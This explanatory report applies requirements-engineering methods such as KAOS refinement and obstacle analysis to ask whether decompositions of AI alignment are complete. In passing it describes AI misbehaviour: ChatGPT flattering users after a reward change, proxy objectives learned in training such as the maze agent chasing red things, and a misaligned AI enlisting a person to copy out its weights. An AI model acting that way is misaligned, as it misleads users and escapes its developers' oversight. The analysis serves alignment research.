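# Checking whether decompositions of the AI alignment problem are complete

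## What does it mean for a decomposition of the alignment problem to be complete?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave in line with what people want. Nobody knows how to solve it all at once, so researchers split it up. Some work on writing down the right goal for a system, others on whether training instils that goal, and others on how the system behaves in situations its developers never anticipated. Such a split is a decomposition of the problem, and it is complete if solving all of the parts would solve the whole.

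Software engineers use methods from requirements engineering, the branch of their field that works out what a system has to achieve, to test whether achieving a set of smaller goals would achieve a larger one. Alignment researchers have published plenty of decompositions, but it is often unclear whether a given one is presented as complete, let alone whether it is.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

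ChatGPT is a convenient example because its maker, OpenAI, has described two of its failures in some detail. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, tunes it on examples of good answers, and then runs reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

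The combined score is the *base objective*, the reward or loss function on which developers train a system. Training yields a *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses its actions (here, which answer to give in which conversation). Developers write the base objective, but they get whichever well-scoring policy training happens to find.

On April 25, 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so although a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, OpenAI thinks the ratings probably pushed the model towards agreeing. If so, the policy was doing what the base objective rewarded, and the base objective was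 wrong.

A policy can also go wrong in situations that a reward never covered. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without that personality. Later training also used some of the model's own answers containing creature words as examples, which reinforced the habit.

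Goblins are harmless, but the general difficulty behind them is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that a cow detector trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a cleaner example, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise would produce the same score in every training maze, so the training scores cannot distinguish an agent that goes for doors from one that goes for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the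 agent that goes for red things may still navigate very well, but it will go to a red object instead of a door.

### The vocabulary

Hubinger and colleagues supplied much of the language that alignment researchers use for these failures. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on some objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense. If the trained model is one too, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the objective its search uses is its *mesa-objective*. Many trained models may not be optimisers, in which case they have no mesa-objective. A system's *behavioural objective* is the objective that best describes its behaviour. Arguably everything has one, though it may be as trivial as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

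Six terms build on these.

- *Outer alignment*: the base objective captures what people want.
- *Inner alignment*: the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective.
- *Objective robustness*: the behavioural objective stays in line with the base objective under distribution shift.
- *Capability robustness*: the system pursues its behavioural objective competently under distribution shift.
- *Intent alignment*: the system is trying to do what people want, whether or not it succeeds.
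- *Impact alignment*: the system does not in fact take actions that people would judge bad or catastrophic.

The maze agent that skilfully collects red objects has capability robustness but lacks objective robustness. Intent alignment goes back to Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls it simply "alignment". In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to do what the user wants. Other authors define several of these terms slightly differently, which matters when deriving one property from another.

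### Lists, classifications and refinements

Researchers use "decomposition" for at least three things, and only one of them can be complete or incomplete in the sense above.

A decomposition is often just a list of research areas or desirable properties. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), organises the field around four principles, abbreviated RICE: robustness (the system works reliably across varied conditions), interpretability (people can understand its reasoning), controllability (people can direct it and intervene) and ethicality (it respects society's norms and values). It presents these "in no particular order", both as characteristics an aligned system should have and as intermediate objectives towards alignment. That an aligned system should have all four does not imply that any system with all four is aligned. The survey also divides research into four areas,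 including learning from feedback and governance, and notes that the areas and principles do not match one to one.

DeepMind's 2018 scheme is also a list. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted technical AI safety into specification (saying what the system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in operation). The announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), quotes their hope that the three areas cover enough ground "to provide a useful categorisation" for research. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories for safety problems.

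Ji and colleagues don't claim that RICE is sufficient, so a critic who says it omits something important is questioning its usefulness, not identifying a logical error. Someone who uses such a list as a checklist and concludes that a system meeting every item is safe has added the claim of sufficiency and needs to argue for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a related point about the popular trio "honest, harmless and helpful". Developers still have to turn the three into criteria for training and evaluation, and those criteria may have gaps.

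Other decompositions classify failures. The natural test for these is whether every failure falls into some class, preferably only one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks because each calls for different countermeasures. They say that these areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the company would fall under both misuse and misalignment.

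An exhaustive classification of failures would give a complete decomposition of the problem. Preventing every class of failure would be a sufficient plan, because no failure would fall outside the classes, even if some classes overlapped. A classification that omits some failures gives no such guarantee, however neat its categories are.

The remaining decompositions do claim sufficiency. Requirements engineers use the term *refinement* for a set of subgoals offered as a way to achieve a goal. A refinement is complete if the subgoals, together with stated facts about the world, logically entail the goal. One counterexample, meaning a possible situation in which every subgoal holds but the goal fails, is enough to refute a claim of completeness.

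A claim that solving certain problems is necessary for alignment is easily misread as a claim that solving them is sufficient. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that if developers cannot reliably prevent mesa-optimisers, some solution to both the outer and the inner alignment problem will be *necessary*. This leaves open whether the two solutions would be enough, but the common shorthand "alignment is outer alignment plus inner alignment" implies that they would be.

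### What goes wrong when the parts do not add up

If a decomposition is incomplete, every team can succeed at its own part and the whole can still fail. The flattering version of ChatGPT is a small example. OpenAI often tests changes to training separately and then combines them. Its early assessment was that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked flattery.

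OpenAI could undo that mistake in about a day, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about systems for which there may be no second try. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research behind an overall safety assessment, and argue that the assessment could be catastrophically wrong "even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong", because errors can be correlated. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, both tests miss it one time in a hundred. If both tests depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may miss it together one time in ten, even though each test's stated error rate is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues are writing about evidence rather than subgoals, but a set of correct subgoals has the same weakness when nobody has examined how they fit together.

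An incomplete decomposition also distorts what people work on. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) observed in its 2025 research agenda that the dependencies between areas of alignment research are hard to spot. Researchers therefore drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter to the system as a whole. To counter this, the team breaks proposals for alignment into outlines of a safety argument and looks for gaps.

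Entailment is a demanding standard, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a statistical one instead. They picture a large population of specific requirements, such as "stops fully at stop signs" for a self-driving car, and developers train the system on a sample of them. They then measure how much worse the system does on the whole population than on the training requirements. Their simplest method estimates this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² freshly drawn requirements, rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is 3,506 requirements, with ten test examples for each. Most lists come with no such measure of how far success on them extends beyond them. But somebody has to choose the population, and we still need to ask whether that population is complete. If it omits something that people care about, a small gap is no evidence about how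 the system handles it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count choosing faithful requirements among the open challenges.

### Complete with respect to what?

A set of subgoals can be complete only relative to a *top goal*, the property the decomposition is meant to secure. Ji and colleagues note that "alignment" has no universally accepted definition that could serve as this goal.

Whether a decomposition is complete depends on its top goal. A set of subgoals that guarantees intent alignment is complete if the top goal is that the system tries to do what its user wants, but not if the top goal is that the system never takes a catastrophic action. Christiano's well-meaning assistant can still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line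 and causes a blackout because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They call this a mistake rather than misalignment, since the agent did not knowingly go against its developer's intent. The case can therefore count as a success if the top goal is "no misalignment", but not if the top goal is impact alignment, at least if the blackout is bad enough.

The top goal can also cover more than one system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that individually aligned systems can still form harmful collectives, so a decomposition that is complete for one system may be badly incomplete for a society of them.

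Authors can therefore easily make a decomposition complete by lowering the goal until the parts reach it. This is legitimate as long as they state the goal. But a completeness check is useless if the goal changes afterward. Großmann imagines an AI system in 2000 that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The system looks aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a critic who judged by outcomes alone could call the same system misaligned. No decomposition could pass under that rule, since any bad surprise would count as something the subgoals should have ruled out.

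### From implication diagrams to AND/OR graphs

Explicit claims of sufficiency entered the discussion of outer and inner alignment in 2020, when Evan Hubinger drew a diagram of the main terms with impact alignment at the top. The arrows are implications, so solving the subproblems beneath a problem solves that problem, but solving the problem does not necessarily solve its subproblems. In 2021 Abram Demski redrew the diagram as an and-or graph, which shows which subgoals suffice only together and which are alternative routes to the same goal. He then revised the graph because researchers on different routes were defining the terms differently.

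Requirements engineers use the same kind of graph and have a set of tests for it. Hubinger and Demski gave brief reasons for their arrows but did not apply these tests, and no published work appears to have applied them in full to any of the main decompositions of alignment. The checks for completeness, consistency and redundancy in the following sections are therefore original to this report and based on the published definitions. The researchers who proposed the decompositions might dispute the results.

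## How do requirements engineers test whether subgoals add up to a goal?

The tests depend on a distinction between what software does and what people want to happen in the world. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses the example of a car that releases its own handbrake. Drivers want the brake to release when the motor speeds up, but the software cannot act on the brake directly. It reads one variable, which a sensor sets, and writes another, which controls an actuator. Its developers can specify only that the software sets the second variable to "off" when the first is "up".

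To conclude that software meeting that specification will release the brake, we have to assume that the sensor variable is "up" exactly when the motor is speeding up, and that the brake comes off exactly when the control variable is "off". If either assumption is false, the software can meet its specification while the brake stays on.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the general relation in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997):

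D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the assumptions about the domain (the part of the world where the software must work), S for the specification and R for the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", which here means that R holds in every possible situation in which D and S both hold.

An entailment can be valid even though D is false. Van Lamsweerde mentions an Airbus A320 that had a serious incident while landing in Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, but an aquaplaning plane moves without its wheels turning. Checking the entailment would not have revealed this, because the error was in a premise.

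### Goals, agents and AND/OR graphs

KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", extends this single entailment to a tree of entailments. According to Respect-IT's *A KAOS Tutorial* (2007), the method began in 1990 as a collaboration between the University of Oregon and the University of Louvain.

A *goal* in KAOS states what the system, including the people and devices around the software, should achieve. Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* gives the example that train doors shall be closed while the train is moving. A *domain property* is a fact about the world that holds whatever the system does. For example, a train is moving if and only if its speed is not zero. Engineers can negotiate, weaken or abandon a goal, but not a domain property.

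Engineers keep splitting goals until they can make a single *agent* responsible for each leaf goal. An agent is any active component, including a person, a device or a program. A leaf goal is a *requirement* if its agent is part of the new software. Otherwise it is an *expectation*, which the software cannot enforce. For instance, the train controller is required to keep the doors closed while the measured speed is not zero, and passengers are expected to get off when the doors open at their destination.

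The controller's requirement looks like the original goal but does not entail it, because the goal concerns actual movement and the requirement concerns measured speed. If a faulty sensor reads zero on a moving train, the controller can open the doors without violating its requirement. The refinement therefore also needs the assumption that the sensor is accurate. Engineers cannot give the controller the original goal instead, because the controller cannot observe the train's true speed. An agent can take on a goal only if it can monitor what the goal refers to and control what the goal constrains.

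Learned components make it harder to rely on a leaf goal. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) read D, S ⊨ R as a statement of alignment between what stakeholders require and what a system does. They point out that S is often underspecified in a machine learning system because the system learns its behaviour from data. In their example of a self-driving car, one component has to detect every pedestrian crossing and another has to brake at it, given the domain property that the crossing is visible. But in a simulator, the car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with small children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather. A refinement can be complete even if nobody knows how to build a component that meets its leaf goal.

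Adding safeguards around a component does not necessarily solve this. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, used KAOS to design a gate for AI agents that calls in a human when a risk score gets too high. They applied it to recorded runs of seven language models. The gate meaningfully improved refusals of harmful tasks only for the two models that had already refused more than 80% of them.

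Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, defines an AND-refinement as a set of subgoals such that satisfying all of them is sufficient for satisfying the parent goal. An OR-refinement offers several such sets, any one of which is sufficient. (Goals that a system can meet only to a degree, such as low cost, follow looser rules.) Engineers can then chain the entailments up the tree, from the leaf goals through their parents to the top goal. If one refinement in the chain is incomplete, the leaf goals no longer guarantee the top goal through that chain.

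### A tree for sending out ambulances

The running example in van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* is an ambulance service. Its top goal is

IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14 min AmbulanceOnScene

The symbol ◊ means "at some time in the future", here within 14 minutes, and ⇒ means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is true as well. So whenever someone reports an incident, an ambulance has to be on the scene within 14 minutes. Van Lamsweerde splits the goal like this:

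- When someone reports an incident, an ambulance is on the scene in time.
  - When someone reports an incident, the service allocates an ambulance.
  - When the service has allocated an ambulance, it is on the scene in time.
    - When the service has allocated an ambulance, it mobilises that ambulance.
      - It does so if the ambulance is on the road.
      - It does so if the ambulance is at its station.
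    - When the service has mobilised an ambulance, the ambulance staff get it to the scene.

The top two splits follow the *milestone* pattern. Let C be the current condition, T the target and M something that happens on the way. Then C ⇒ ◊M and M ⇒ ◊T entail C ⇒ ◊T, because M eventually follows C and T eventually follows M. In the first split, C is the report, M is the allocation and T is the arrival. The second split starts from the allocation and uses mobilisation as its milestone.

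The split between ambulances on the road and ambulances at their stations follows the *decomposition-by-cases* pattern. If the service mobilises every allocated ambulance in both groups, it mobilises every allocated ambulance, provided there are no others. This condition is a domain property, and the refinement is incomplete without it. If an allocated ambulance is still at a hospital, handing over a patient, and counts as neither on the road nor at its station, the service can meet both subgoals without ever mobilising it. Similarly, preventing every alignment failure on a list does not ensure alignment if the list is incomplete.

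*Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) introduced patterns of this kind. An engineer proves a pattern once in general form, and anyone can then reuse it by filling in the letters.

Changing one symbol can make a pattern invalid. In its general form, decomposition by cases has a separate target for each case, T1 and T2, and needs a premise that leads from these to T. Van Lamsweerde's diagram of the pattern gives this premise as T1 ∧ T2 ⇒ ◊T, where ∧ means "and". This is presumably a misprint for T1 ∨ T2 ⇒ ◊T, with "or". If only the first case ever applies, the system may reach T1 and never T2. The printed premise then doesn't guarantee T, so T may never happen. The ambulance tree is unaffected because both of its cases have the same target, a mobilised ambulance.

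### Completeness, consistency and minimality

Van Lamsweerde calls a refinement correct if it meets three conditions. Let G be the parent goal, SG1 to SGn its subgoals, and Dom the known domain properties.

- Completeness: {SG1, ..., SGn, Dom} ⊨ G. The subgoals and the domain properties together entail the goal.
- Consistency: {SG1, ..., SGn, Dom} ⊭ false. They do not entail a contradiction, so it is possible for them all to hold together.
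- Minimality: {∧j≠i SGj, Dom} ⊭ G for each i from 1 to n. Whichever subgoal one leaves out, the rest no longer entail the goal.

The completeness test needs the consistency condition because a contradiction entails every statement. Two subgoals that can never both be satisfied would therefore pass the completeness test for any parent goal, including "no AI system ever causes harm".

But consistency is easy to achieve, especially when goals are conditional. For example, the ambulance goals are all satisfied in a town where nobody ever reports an incident. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey also describes a stricter test, which checks for *divergence*. Goals diverge if they contradict each other under some possible condition, and dropping any one of them would remove the contradiction.

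Suppose the ambulance service adds the goal that an ambulance on its way to an incident always continues until it arrives. A second incident is then reported, and the only ambulance that could get there in time is already on its way to the first and would have to divert now. Another ambulance could still reach the first incident in time. Meeting the 14-minute goal therefore requires diverting the ambulance, which the new goal forbids. The two goals are compatible on most days, so a check that only looks for a situation in which both can be met would miss the conflict.

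A subgoal in a minimal refinement is not always necessary for the goal. The ambulance tree includes two ways to mobilise an ambulance, by fax and by phone, with the domain property that either is enough. An AND-refinement that required both would be complete but not minimal, because the fax alone would mobilise the ambulance. A refinement with only the fax is minimal, because removing the fax would leave no subgoal that mobilises an ambulance. But the fax is not necessary for the goal, because the service could phone instead.

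Minimality means only that no subgoal is redundant within one refinement. For a subgoal to be necessary, the parent goal, together with the domain properties, has to entail it: {G, Dom} ⊨ SGi. Completeness is the reverse entailment, from subgoals to goal, so necessity needs a separate argument. Showing that one plan for building a safe system needs both outer and inner alignment would not show that every plan does.

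### Searching for a counterexample

One can test completeness by trying to make it fail. The subgoals fail to entail the goal exactly when there is some possible course of events that makes this formula true:

SG1 ∧ ... ∧ SGn ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the formula describes a world in which every subgoal and domain property holds but the goal fails.

Suppose the ambulance service allows 3 minutes to allocate an ambulance, 3 to mobilise it and 11 for the drive. If someone reports an incident at 12:00, the service could allocate an ambulance at 12:03, mobilise it at 12:06 and get it to the scene at 12:17. Each step would meet its deadline, but the ambulance would miss the 14-minute target by three minutes. This plan satisfies the milestone pattern without deadlines, since the ambulance does arrive eventually. The pattern with deadlines also requires the three limits to add up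 to 14 minutes or less.

Software can do this search. The engineer picks specific objects, such as two trains and three stretches of track, and a maximum length for the sequence of events. A tool then translates the formula into one that a SAT solver can handle. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. If it finds one, the tool translates the result back into a sequence of events involving the trains.

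Van Lamsweerde describes such a search on a goal for a railway, that a train on one block of track eventually gets to the next. Two subgoals come to mind. The signal for the next block eventually turns to "go", and a train whose signal is at "go" eventually moves on. These sound sufficient, but a tool called FAUST found a counterexample in which the train goes back to the previous block. The refinement lacked a subgoal that the train waits where it is until it moves on to the next block. An engineer could also have found the gap by comparing the two subgoals with a pattern that has three:

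- C ⇒ ◊D: the signal eventually turns to "go".
- C ∧ D ⇒ ◊T: a train with a "go" signal eventually moves to the next block.
- C ⇒ C W T: the train stays on its block unless it reaches the next one.

C stands for the train being on its block, D for the "go" signal, and T for the train's arrival on the next block. W means "always in the future unless".

When a counterexample reveals a gap, the engineer may need to add a subgoal, state a forgotten domain property that rules the situation out (perhaps trains on this line cannot reverse), or weaken a parent goal that is too ambitious. A new domain property repairs the refinement only if it is true, and adding one is tempting because nobody has to do any work to satisfy it.

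A search of this kind can find nothing even when the decomposition is incomplete, because a counterexample may involve a third train or a longer sequence of events. A theorem prover can establish the entailment in general, but it takes an expert to operate and gives little help when the proof fails. Different versions of the method can also require different proofs. *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications* (2018) describes a related method with a stricter OR, in which the conditions for starting one alternative must be false once the system has achieved the other.

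In KAOS, van Lamsweerde recommends formal analysis only when and where an engineer needs it, and goals can otherwise stay in plain language. Published decompositions of alignment are also mostly in plain language, with phrases such as "what people want" that no SAT solver can interpret. One can still search for a counterexample by hand, by describing a possible situation, confirming that each subgoal holds in it and that it violates no domain property, and then showing that the top goal fails.

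Even a successful proof covers only the goals and domain properties that someone thought to write down. In Respect-IT's tutorial, engineers review the goal model with users and domain experts to find out whether it is complete. Requirements engineers also search systematically for *obstacles*, conditions that would make a goal fail.

### What if the system has goals of its own?

All the goals in the ambulance tree belong to people who want ambulances to arrive. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, argue that requirements engineering in general considers only people's goals, and that this may not be enough for AI systems far more capable than humans. They expect such a system to form its own goals while running, and existing formulations of the requirements problem don't account for these.

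Kaindl and Ferdigg look at several extensions of Zave and Jackson's relation. One adds stakeholders' preferences and replaces strict entailment with a weaker relation that new information can overturn. Another covers adaptive systems, which switch between configurations when they detect that they are not meeting their requirements. Both still deal only with stakeholders' goals. Tropos, a method for building software out of agents, also gives the agents goals, by breaking down the stakeholders' goals. If developers do this correctly, the two sets of goals are aligned, but the developers do it at design time.

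The objection applies to some safety measures more than others. Kaindl and Ferdigg think current methods can probably handle limits on what a system can do, such as confining it or shutting it down when a test detects danger. Engineers can write these limits as ordinary constraints. Shaping the system's own goals is harder. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a new formulation that covers the goals of both stakeholders and system, including goals the system changes at run time, but they do not supply one.

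A mesa-optimiser raises much the same problem even if its goals don't change at run time. Training produces its mesa-objective, which may be one that no stakeholder holds and no developer assigned.

KAOS has some ways to describe agents with aims of their own. Engineers can record which goals an agent wishes for, and should avoid giving it a goal that conflicts with those wishes. In *Requirements Engineering: From Craft to Discipline*, van Lamsweerde adds that a model can include agents' beliefs, which helps in analysing threats. For security, engineers write down an attacker's "anti-goals" and work out how the attacker might achieve them. The method can represent these wishes, beliefs and anti-goals even though none of them is a goal of the stakeholders.

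One could likewise treat an AI system's objective as a fact about an agent rather than a goal in the tree. The three correctness conditions then need no change, but somebody has to get the fact right. For the maze agent of Hubinger and colleagues, suppose the goal is that the agent reaches a door in every maze that has one. The subgoal is that the agent competently reaches whatever it is pursuing, and the assumption is that it is pursuing doors. Together these entail the goal. If the agent is in fact pursuing red things, the assumption is false, so the entailment does not guarantee that the goal is met, and nobody could detect the error from the training scores.

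The prediction of what the system will pursue therefore becomes a domain assumption, and everything above it in the tree depends on it. It is what van Lamsweerde calls a *domain hypothesis*, a descriptive assumption that may not always hold. It is not strictly a domain property, which would hold regardless of what anyone does. If the system can also form new goals at run time, as Kaindl and Ferdigg expect, the hypothesis has to cover every goal it might later adopt, or at least rule out the dangerous ones.

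Developers can instead make the hypothesis a goal and take responsibility for achieving it. Researchers do this when they list inner alignment, the agreement of the mesa-objective with the base objective, as a subproblem. Stating this agreement as a goal is more honest than assuming it, but the developers still have to be able to achieve it. They control the reward and the training mazes. To know whether they have succeeded, they would also have to find out what the agent is pursuing.

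## How does obstacle analysis find what a list of subgoals has missed?

Even a complete refinement depends on its leaf goals and assumptions, and people who write these down tend to be too optimistic. They may overlook, for example, that ambulance crews get lost. In obstacle analysis, engineers work out what could make a goal fail, then add or change goals to deal with those obstacles.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), define an *obstacle* O to a goal G by two conditions:

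- Obstruction: {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. Given the known domain properties, the goal fails if O occurs.
- Domain consistency: {O, Dom} ⊭ false. O does not contradict the domain properties, so as far as anyone knows it could occur.

The second condition keeps engineers from spending time on impossible failures. Suppose a device has to raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. An engineer might worry that it could be running at low pressure but stay silent because it is still starting up. If the device is never starting up and running at the same time, this is not an obstacle.

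If an obstacle can block a parent goal while all its subgoals hold, the refinement is incomplete. Van Lamsweerde and Letier nevertheless recommend starting from the leaf goals, because the obstacles to a high-level goal are vague. For example, it is easier to say how a crew might fail to reach an address than how an ambulance service might fail. An obstacle to a leaf goal shows that something the refinement relies on may not hold, but it doesn't show that the refinement is incomplete.

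A set of obstacles O1 to On is *domain-complete* for G if

{¬O1, ..., ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

In other words, if none of the obstacles occurs, the known domain properties guarantee the goal.

### The runway example

How much this depends on Dom is clear from a version of the aquaplaning problem that van Lamsweerde and Letier work through. The goal is that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, is available whenever the plane is moving on the runway:

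MovingOnRunway ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

The milestone pattern splits this into an assumption about the world and a requirement on the software:

- MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning
- WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

The refinement is complete, but the assumption fails if the plane is ever moving on the runway without its wheels turning:

◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning)

To find out how that could happen, engineers write down what they know about turning wheels:

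- D1: WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut
- D2: WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked
- D3: WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

Each property yields an obstacle. The plane may be moving on the runway with its wheels not out (O1), with its wheels blocked (O2) or while aquaplaning (O3). If it is aquaplaning, for example, D3 implies that its wheels are not turning, so the assumption is false.

Now suppose that none of the three obstacles occurs. Whenever the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are out and free, and it is not aquaplaning. It is tempting to conclude that the wheels are turning, but D1 to D3 don't imply this. They say what has to be true if the wheels are turning, not what is enough to make them turn. The conclusion needs a fourth property:

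D4: MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning ⇒ WheelsTurning

If the engineers know D4, their list of obstacles is domain-complete. If they don't, the same list for the same plane is incomplete.

D4 also has to be true, but it isn't strictly true, because a landing plane's wheels are normally still when they touch the runway and take a moment to spin up. This delay may not matter for braking, but it illustrates how engineers can prove a list complete from a premise with an exception nobody thought of.

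The same problem is harder to solve for the assumption that the maze agent is pursuing doors. It is easy to name an obstacle, such as a colour that every door in training happens to share. But a counterpart to D4 would state conditions that guarantee training produces an agent that pursues doors, and nobody has established such conditions. Without them, no list of the ways training can instil the wrong objective is domain-complete.

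### Working backwards from a failure

Engineers can derive obstacles systematically by *regression*, which means reasoning backwards from the failure of a goal to what might cause it.

1. Negate the goal, and treat the result as a first, very general obstacle.
2. Find a domain property A ⇒ B whose right side, B, matches some part of that obstacle.
3. Replace the matching part with A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the obstacle is specific enough for someone to describe how it could happen and what to do about it.

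Since A entails B, the new condition entails the old one and so still obstructs the goal. This holds only if the matching part is not inside a negation. The engineer then has to check that the new condition is possible in the domain.

Van Lamsweerde applies this to another goal of the ambulance service, that once an ambulance is on the scene, the incident is eventually resolved:

AmbulanceOnScene ⇒ ◊IncidentResolved

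Its negation is

◊(AmbulanceOnScene ∧ □¬IncidentResolved)

where □ means "always from then on". At some point an ambulance is on the scene, but the incident is never resolved.

One domain property is that an incident is resolved only if injured people who need care have received it, so the incident is unresolved while any of them still lacks that care. Substituting this into the negated goal gives a more specific obstacle, in which an ambulance arrives but an injured person never gets the care they need. Another property, that an incident is resolved only if the injured have been admitted to hospital, leads to a separate obstacle.

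The engineer can then look for causes of the missing care. A crew needs the right equipment to provide care, so one possible cause is an ambulance that arrives without it.

Regression can start from an incomplete description of the domain, because engineers can add to it as they go. For each goal, they ask people who know the domain what has to be true for the target condition to hold. Every answer is a new domain property and suggests a new obstacle.

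Engineers look for missing obstacles by writing a catch-all condition in which the goal fails although none of the listed obstacles occurs. In the runway example, the catch-all is that the plane is moving but its wheels are not turning, even though they are out and free and the plane is not aquaplaning. If the domain properties rule this out, as D4 does, the list is domain-complete. If they don't, the engineers try to regress the catch-all to something more specific. Adding the catch-all itself to the list would make the list complete, but "something else goes wrong" doesn't identify anything to prevent. A classification of alignment failures made exhaustive by an "other" category would have the same weakness.

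Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their techniques on the London Ambulance Service, whose computerised dispatch system failed twice, in October and November 1992. They reconstructed its goals from the official inquiry report and derived obstacles for each leaf goal, using regression, ready-made patterns and rules of thumb. One such rule is to ask whether an agent's information about something it has to monitor could be missing, late or wrong. The resulting obstacles covered the problems that occurred in both failures, and many others that could have occurred but didn't.

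This is encouraging, but the test was done in hindsight, since the report they used to reconstruct the goals also described what had gone wrong. Engineers working before the failures would have had to think of the same domain properties without that help.

### Can software find the obstacles?

Regressing goals by hand is laborious. In *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (2012), Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues automate much of the work by combining a model checker with a learning program. A model checker looks for a behaviour that a model allows but that violates a given property.

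Their example is a train that has to stop when a signal turns to "stop". The known domain properties are that the train stops only if the driver is responsive and only if the signal is visible. The method goes through a cycle:

1. A tool builds a model of all the behaviours that the known properties allow.
2. The model checker looks for a behaviour that violates the goal. It finds one in which the signal turns to "stop" and the driver ignores it.
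3. The model checker looks for a behaviour in which the signal turns to "stop" and the train does stop. (If it could choose any behaviour that satisfies the goal, it might choose one in which the signal never turns to "stop", which would be no help.)
4. The learning program looks for a general condition that is true of the failure but not of the success. One such condition is that the signal is at "stop" and the driver is unresponsive.
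5. An engineer chooses the proposed obstacles that seem likely and severe, and can add any domain properties they bring to mind.
6. The tool adds the negations of the chosen obstacles to the known properties, and the cycle starts again.

In the next round, the driver always responds, so the model checker has to look for another failure, such as fog hiding the signal. The process ends when the model checker can't find any more. Alrajeh and colleagues guarantee that the process converges to a domain-complete set, and every obstacle it generates is consistent with the known domain.

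The guarantee still holds only for the domain as described. The learning program builds its conditions from the terms the engineers supply, so if they never mention brakes, its conditions will not include brake failure.

### What can engineers do about an obstacle?

Engineers then decide which obstacles are likely and severe enough to need action. In London, one obstacle was that a crew at a station might take an order meant for another ambulance. Van Lamsweerde and Letier trace many of the reported failures to poor handling of this obstacle, and describe several ways to resolve it:

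- Prevent it. A new goal says that no ambulance leaves without an order of its own, and an automatic system at the station could enforce this.
- Reassign responsibility. The orders stop naming a particular ambulance, and the crews decide which one to send.
- Mitigate it. The crew tells the radio operator which ambulance has left, so that the system at least has the right information.
- Change the domain. The printed order no longer gives the location of the incident, which appears only on a terminal inside the allocated ambulance. This would be risky if the terminals often break down.

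Engineers can also tolerate an obstacle and repair the damage afterwards, for instance by sending a second ambulance if the first one gets lost. If the consequences are minor, they can choose to do nothing.

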